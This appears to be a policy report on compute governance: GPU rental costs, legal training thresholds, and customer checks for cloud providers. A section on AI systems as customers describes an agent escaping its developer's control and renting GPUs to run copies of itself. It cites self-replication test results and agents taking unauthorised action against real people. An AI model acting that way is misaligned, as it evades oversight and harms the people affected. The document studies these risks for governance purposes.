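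H100 rents rose in 2026, so cheaper hardware doesn't explain that year's improvement. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites Ornn data that put the rise at 54% by late October, though another report of Ornn's data gives 35%. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that trend continued, better training methods more than made up for the higher rents.

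### Legal thresholds for training

Several laws use computation to decide which models need extra oversight. BIS set the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling closed models at 10²⁶ operations because it considered training computation a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The table shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, and what they would cost at Sarı's reserved price.

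| Training computation | Where governments have used it | H100s for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model; President Biden's revoked order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 33 | $230,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 3,250 | $23 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the former AI Diffusion Rule | 32,500 | $230 million |

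A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that does. The duties fall on the developer, so a cloud that rents out 3,250 H100s doesn't have to report the training run. A customer with 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach the threshold.

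Thresholds designed for chatbots fit specialised models poorly. Evo 2, a DNA model the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the standard estimate, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what 758 H100s can do in 90 days. A cluster that chatbot developers would consider tiny could therefore have trained one of the most advanced biological models.

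Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that such filtering works for openly published protein models, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning, which costs far less than training from scratch.

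### Starting from a published model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. A customer who starts with one gets the results of an expensive training run for free and pays only to modify the model.

In March 2025 Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced FoxBrain, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that it had fine-tuned for Traditional Chinese and for reasoning. The work took 120 H100s about four weeks. Foxconn counted 2,688 GPU-days, which would cost about $250,000 at Sarı's on-demand price of $3.92 per GPU-hour. Smaller changes are much cheaper, since a customer can keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of extra ones.

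Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. In AISI's experiments on political persuasion, small open models trained to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. This training increased persuasiveness more than making the model bigger did, but it also made the model's claims less accurate.

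Reinforcement learning, the method behind INTELLECT-2, takes more computation. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek reported that it had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 78%. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing R1's training data took 147,000 GPU-hours in total. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At $3.92, it would be about $580,000.

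The 512 GPUs had an aggregate TPP of about 8.1 million, two-thirds of the remote-access threshold. The 147,000 GPU-hours were about 5% of what DeepSeek had used to train V3. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. R1-style training on a published model would use much less than that.

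The largest developers have since used far more computation for reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that it had used about as much for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. If so, 758 H100s would need about 26 years to repeat the reinforcement learning alone. A small cluster can greatly improve an open model, but it can't reproduce what the leading labs now do after the initial training.

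Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, and trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on them. Training the new model, s1, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $27 at $3.92 an hour. The original model scored 27% on the AIME math exam, and s1 scored 50%. The cost was low partly because the original model had already learned most of what it needed, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering.

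Much larger distillation efforts probably exist, but no public account gives the hardware or cost of the one that the White House accused Moonshot of. The company that sells access to the model being copied is better placed to notice distillation than the GPU provider, because it can see unusually many questions from connected accounts, while the GPU provider sees an ordinary training run.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computation cost more than $5 million. That is close to the price of renting 758 H100s for 90 days, and nearly 200,000 times what it would cost to train s1.

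### Running many copies

A model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 600 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so one copy just fits, with little room left for the text it is processing. The 758 GPUs could therefore hold at most 94 copies. Giving each copy two servers would be more practical and would allow 47 copies. A model twice the size would need two servers per copy just to fit, so the limit would also be 47.

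Each copy can work on many requests at once, so 47 copies could serve far more than 47 users. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for a day when it served V3 and R1 on an average of 1,814 H800s. They produced 168 billion tokens, and each user received about 20 to 22 tokens a second. At the same output per GPU and speed per user, 758 GPUs could handle nearly 39,000 conversations at once. DeepSeek calculated its costs for the day as $87,072, at $2 per GPU-hour. Renting 758 H100s at $3.92 per GPU-hour would cost about $71,000 a day. A cluster would support fewer agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) than conversations, because agents read long files and keep much more text in memory.

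Even a small team of agents can do substantial work. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that 16 copies of Claude had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler could build a working version of Linux. The work took about two weeks and cost just under $20,000 at Anthropic's prices, though Anthropic didn't disclose the hardware. Claude is a closed model, but open models have been catching up with closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

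AISI has also found that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computation while working. A customer could therefore get better results from an unchanged model by renting more GPUs or waiting longer. Legal thresholds based on training don't count this computation, but the remote-access rule's capacity limit does.

### AI systems as customers

An AI agent could rent GPUs. If a person gave it an account and a budget, the provider would have a human customer to identify. The greater worry is an agent that escapes its developer's control and rents machines to run copies of itself.

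*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that AISI introduced in April 2025, tests the abilities such a system would need, including getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The five leading models in the first study did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks. They could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks.

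Later models did better. On the 11 of the 20 groups of tasks that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running.

AISI cautions that these tasks are simpler than what a system would face in the real world, where it would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed. AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed under those conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself without being asked. It has since reported that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. That weakens the assumption that agents stay within their instructions, but taking unauthorised action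 is different from setting up an independent copy.

An AI system that couldn't pass a bank's identity check might still be able to rent GPUs from a provider that asks for very little information, such as Akash or Vast.ai, although AISI's results don't show whether any model could do so unaided.

The system would also need a steady income or stolen funds, because eight H100s, just enough to run one copy of a model like Kimi K2.5, cost about $5,300 a week. A closed model would have to steal its own weights as well, whereas an agent based on an open model could download them. Any rule aimed at large clusters would not cover this kind of rental, because one server has about 1% of the computing power that triggers the remote-access rule.

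### Whether small rentals can be left alone

People who would leave small rentals unregulated argue that the most dangerous capabilities appear first in models trained on very large clusters. A government that watches those clusters gets time to prepare before others can copy the results. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the remote-access threshold as "a very small cluster's worth of compute", and reports that BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year. Checking every customer who rents eight GPUs would take far more paperwork, most of it about students and startups.

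OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b gave this view some support in 2025. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI judged below its threshold for high risk in those fields. An attacker with a small cluster would presumably have done no better than OpenAI's staff.

But o3 dates from April 2025, and open models have improved a lot since. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models generally trailed closed ones by four to eight months, depending on the test. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart in July 2026 found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. Watching large clusters therefore delays the spread of dangerous capabilities, but apparently by months rather than years. Once an open model has a dangerous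 capability, anyone with a few GPUs can use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

How dangerous this makes small rentals depends partly on how much the models help people cause harm, and the evidence in biology is mixed. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. But carrying out a protocol is harder than writing one. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, those with access to mid-2025 models completed the full set of tasks no more often than those with only the internet. A similar trial with newer open models, fine-tuned and without safeguards, would do more to settle the disagreement than another estimate of training computation.

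The amount of computation a harmful use needs is also important evidence. If 16 GPUs can do the job in half an hour, lowering the threshold from 758 H100s to 76 would make no difference, and a limit of eight GPUs would only make the job take an hour. In that case, the useful controls would be on the release of open models or on later steps such as the purchase of DNA.

Reinforcement learning and large groups of agents, by contrast, need hundreds of GPUs or a long time. DeepSeek's work on R1 would take about eight days on 758 H100s but 81 days on 76. A provider that checks customers renting a hundred or more GPUs would have a reasonable chance of encountering someone who wants to do this work. A hundred H100s rent for more than $9,000 a day, which would cover the cost of asking a few questions.

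## Whether more providers make control easier or harder

When one provider refuses a suspicious customer, the customer can try another, and hundreds of providers offer far more chances than three hyperscalers do. But a customer who needs thousands of GPUs may have to rent from many providers at once, and any of them could report the customer. The first proposals to regulate compute through its providers were designed mainly for large clouds.

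### Compute providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require customer checks modelled on those of banks. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and convert them into FLOP. Before the total passed a threshold, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask what the computing was for and whether anyone was subletting it. It would report high-risk customers to the government but wouldn't read anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the computation used for GPT-4, so that the checks would affect only a few customers of a few well-resourced clouds.

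They preferred this to relying on chip controls alone because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese renters, which they thought would lose American clouds customers and push China to build its own supply.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for providers, who would help protect models from theft, keep records, check what AI developers told regulators and cut off those who broke the rules. The paper also considered that a customer could train a model partly with one provider and then move to another, staying below the threshold at both. To catch this, providers would record how fast a customer was computing as well as the total amount of computing.

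Customers who used several providers at once would be harder to catch, but Heim and colleagues thought few could manage it. They assumed that the threshold would be just above the computation used to train the largest existing models, and that the next generation would need about ten times as much. To stay below the threshold, a developer would have to divide its training among more than ten providers, each with an enormous cluster, which few providers had.

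That argument depends on a high threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, whereas the US remote-access rule of November 2026 applies from 758 H100s. Many more companies can supply 757, just below that threshold, than 32,500. New ones can also enter the market quickly because, as McKinsey points out, a neocloud doesn't have to build a hyperscaler's full set of software.

Later proposals contain little about these smaller companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends customer checks at "large-scale compute providers" and gives AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as examples. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) is more relevant. Tan warns that customers can spread training over several data centres, hide behind shell companies and disguise their IP addresses. He also reports a concern that the cost of checks could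 push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, though China currently has few to export. He suggests strict checks on companies linked to the Entity List, with an audit when a renter passes a compute threshold.

Such an audit would miss harmful uses that need little compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether misusing a finished model would take enough compute for a provider to notice.

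Large clouds can miss small customers too. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100s and H100s through AWS. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became public only because Reuters journalists read through Chinese procurement documents. The university had spent about $28,000 through an intermediary, so AWS may never have had its name.

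### Control at the chip seller

Others would put most of the checks higher up the supply chain, where there are fewer companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how exporters could do more, for example by using commercial platforms that search company records for hidden owners.

The supply chain is narrow only at the top, though. Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These rarely sell to the final customer and mostly supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it plans to divert them. Moving control upstream therefore means overseeing many small resellers instead of hundreds of small clouds, except where a cloud buys directly from a manufacturer.

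A check at the time of sale also misses later renters. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors accredited by BIS could review exporters' customer checks and measure how much capacity clouds supply to each customer. They favour auditors partly because BIS is short of money, and they doubt that even the Trump administration's 2027 request of $450 million for the agency would be enough.

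A seller may also fail to keep its chips from a buyer it has decided to refuse. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang is gone. Nvidia's controls still need explaining* cites Malaysian trade data showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The data don't establish a violation, and the processors may have come through another company.

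Regulators can use chip sellers and cloud providers together. Heim and colleagues suggested that a provider's access to the newest chips could depend on whether it followed the oversight rules. The remote-access rule works similarly, because a cloud that can't answer questions about its customers may have trouble buying servers.

### Dispersed supply as a safeguard

People who worry about concentrated power have a reason to want more providers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud control two-thirds of the world's cloud market. All three belong to companies that also sell AI products, so a startup may have to rent from a competitor. If all three refused, the startup would have few other providers to rent from. A government that wanted to shut down a critic's AI project would also need to pressure only a few companies.

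*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes addressing this concentration with rules like those for electricity companies. The proposal would separate cloud companies from some of their other businesses, require them to treat customers neutrally and make it easier to move data to a competitor, according to a summary in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. The proposal also includes know-your-customer checks, so someone can oppose concentrated power and still support checking customers.

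The conflict is mostly over the cost of compliance. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties could keep small companies out of the market and leave more power with the hyperscalers, but they expect a limited effect on competition because only providers with very large clusters would have to comply. A threshold as low as 758 H100s gives small clouds less protection from compliance costs.

Even a market with many sellers can depend on one company. Nvidia reportedly owns 7% of CoreWeave and a small stake in Nebius (Uptime Institute, 2025), and nearly every small cloud depends on it for chips. A government could therefore put pressure on hundreds of providers at once through Nvidia.

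### A simple model

Having many providers can weaken control when each decides independently whether to refuse a barred customer. Suppose each provider refuses such a customer with probability *r*. If the customer tries *n* providers, the probability that at least one accepts is 1 − *r*ⁿ. If each provider refuses 90% of the time, a customer who tries 20 has an 88% chance of getting in. At 99%, the chance is still 18%.

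If a customer who should be refused could try all 588 GPU clouds in the largest directory, each cloud would have to wrongly accept fewer than one such customer in about 11,000 to keep the chance that at least one accepts below 5%. No realistic customer check is that reliable, so better checks alone can't keep a determined customer from renting eight GPUs.

Suppose a customer needs 14,000 H100s and has to rent 700 from each of 20 providers. If each provider independently reports the customer with probability *d*, the customer goes unreported with probability (1 − *d*)²⁰, which is 36% when *d* is only 5%. If each provider could supply only 350 H100s, the customer would need 40 providers, and the probability would fall to 13%.

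A barred customer of this size would also have trouble finding enough providers. If 90% of providers refused it, it would have to apply to about 200 to get 20 acceptances. If 99% refused, it would have to apply to about 2,000, more than three times the number in the directory.

Fragmentation therefore helps customers who need little compute. It exposes those who need a lot only if their many small providers are together more likely to report them than a single large provider would have been. If a customer rents from twenty small providers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If a single large provider would have had an 80% chance of reporting the same customer, fragmentation made the customer harder to catch. A figure of 80% may be reasonable for a large cloud with a legal duty to report, because large clouds have more compliance staff and a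 rental of 14,000 H100s is harder to overlook than one of 700.

One report may not be enough, because a rental of 700 H100s looks lawful on its own. If investigators needed two matching reports to notice the pattern, the customer would escape detection 74% of the time instead of 36%.

The same arithmetic supports the argument for dispersed supply. Suppose each provider wrongly refuses an honest customer 10% of the time. With three independent providers, the chance that all of them refuse is one in a thousand, and with 20 it is negligible. Being able to try another provider protects honest customers from wrongful refusals, but it also lets barred customers in.

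### When providers' decisions are connected

The model assumes that each provider decides independently. In practice, several may use the same blacklist, buy the same screening service or copy one another's rules. The table shows the results if all providers follow a single shared decision half the time, or every time. Each decision still has a 90% chance of refusing a barred customer and a 5% chance of producing a report.

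| How 20 providers decide | A barred customer who needs one provider gets in | A customer who needs all 20 escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | 36% |
| By copying one decision half the time | 49% | 65% |
| By always copying one decision | 10% | 95% |

The earlier result reverses when providers copy each other's customer checks. A shared blacklist makes it much harder for a small customer to keep trying providers until one accepts it. But if all 20 providers rely on one check, a large customer that passes it can rent from them all.

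Avellar and Grunewald point out that a screening platform with old or incomplete data can miss a company with a complicated ownership structure. Ownership can also change quickly. In March 2023 all of Megaspeed's shares went to a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Ltd. By November they belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). A provider still relying on a check from that spring would then have had the wrong owner on record.

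Sharing records, unlike sharing decisions, can reveal a large total rental even when no provider has noticed anything wrong. If 20 providers each tell a central office how much they rent to each customer, the office can add up the rentals and find the 14,000 H100s. Egan and Heim proposed that providers exchange such information, and suggested using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law may restrict such exchanges, but Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats.

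It would be impractical for 588 companies to exchange lists in pairs, because there would be more than 170,000 pairs. A central office could compare the lists instead, but it would hold a sensitive record of who uses AI computing power and how much.

A common supplier can also influence many providers' decisions at once. The chip sellers' reported warning to neoclouds in November 2026, for example, probably led many of them to refuse Chinese companies more often.

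If 19 providers each refuse a barred customer 99% of the time and one refuses only 10% of the time, a customer who tries all 20 has a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one. A customer who knows which provider is careless will go there first. A regulator would therefore gain more by finding that provider than by making the other 19 slightly stricter.

### What banks learned about customer checks

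Banks have faced these problems for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act made them report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim write that regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more structuring, in which customers spread their cash across days and accounts to stay below the limit.

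Congress later made structuring a crime, so a customer who splits a deposit to avoid a report breaks the law even if every bank follows the rules. No equivalent offence clearly covers a company that rents 700 H100s from each of 20 clouds. Creating one would put some of the legal risk on the company, which is the only party certain to know about all 20 rentals.

The chain from a server maker to a small cloud resembles correspondent banking. A bank that can't process dollar payments on its own opens an account with a large US bank, its correspondent. The correspondent must examine the smaller bank's controls, but usually doesn't check each of that bank's customers. Under the remote-access rule, a server maker similarly relies on what a data centre reports about the data centre's customers.

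Such reliance failed in the case of Denmark's Danske Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2022 to deceiving US banks about the customers and controls of its Estonian branch. The branch had sent about $160 billion through those banks for customers outside Estonia. One of the banks stopped processing the branch's dollar payments in 2013, but others continued. A cloud that wanted to hide its main customer could mislead its supplier in the same way, and could look for another supplier if the first became suspicious.

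Fear of penalties has made correspondent banks more cautious, which has hurt small banks and honest customers. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, because it considered such businesses a money-laundering risk. Many Somali families depended on those transfers. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure, but a small cloud that loses its chip supplier may not have grounds for a similar case.

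When a payment processor drops a shop for reasons such as fraud, it adds the shop to a blacklist run by Mastercard, which other processors check before they accept a new shop. An entry normally lasts five years. The list makes it hard for a dishonest shop to find a new processor by trying 20 in turn, but a shop that a processor lists by mistake may be unable to take cards anywhere. A blacklist of GPU renters would need a quick appeal process to avoid the same problem.

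Checks on this scale are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though LexisNexis sells compliance services and so benefits from high figures. The main US agency for money-laundering rules was due to receive $229 million in the 2024 budget. Other agencies also supervise banks, but private firms pay most of the cost. A small cloud has to spread the cost of checks over fewer customers, but if the duty began at a hundred GPUs, it would have far fewer customers to check than a bank does.

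Banks still struggle to identify the people behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help cloud providers with the same problem. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't use the register to find out who owns a typical Delaware company.

### Who could have acted in the reported cases

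In the model, a customer is missed because nobody noticed, but in most of the reported cases somebody had already noticed or could easily have found out.

| Case | Who could have acted | What they knew | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | Aivres and Indosat | The renter's name before delivery | Lawyers thought the rental lawful, and the sale depended on it |
| Tencent in Osaka | Datasection and NauNau Japan | Almost certainly the end customer | Rental seemed lawful, and nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue came through NauNau |
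| ByteDance in Norway | Nscale | The name of ByteDance's subsidiary, and probably its parent | Rental seemed lawful, and the customer provided 73% of revenue |
| Moonshot's talks in Europe | The neoclouds it approached | Moonshot's name and the size of the order | No clear rule against it, though the risk of a ban raised the price |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia, server makers and the US government | Extremely fast growth and, from 2024, a US investigation | No proof of diversion, a profitable customer and records in several countries |
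| Shenzhen University | AWS and the intermediary | AWS perhaps knew only the intermediary | No general duty to identify the final user |
| Charles Parks's mining | Two large clouds | Unusual use and unpaid bills | He used several names and put off their questions |

INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance each rented a whole cluster from a single operator, so fragmentation didn't hide them. Apparently no rule required the operators to report these customers to BIS.

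The evidence about Megaspeed was spread among countries and companies, not among rival clouds, so more checks at small clouds would have added little unless somebody had combined it.

These cases are not a representative sample, because most became public when someone talked to a journalist or left a document where a journalist could find it. A company that quietly rented from 20 small clouds would be less likely to appear in the table, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

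If every operator had been required to report the ultimate user of any rental above a hundred GPUs, Indosat, Datasection and Nscale would each have had to name a Chinese company or lie to a government. Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase would almost certainly have been too small to report. Megaspeed would have had to report on its own customers, and investigators would have needed another source to verify its reports.
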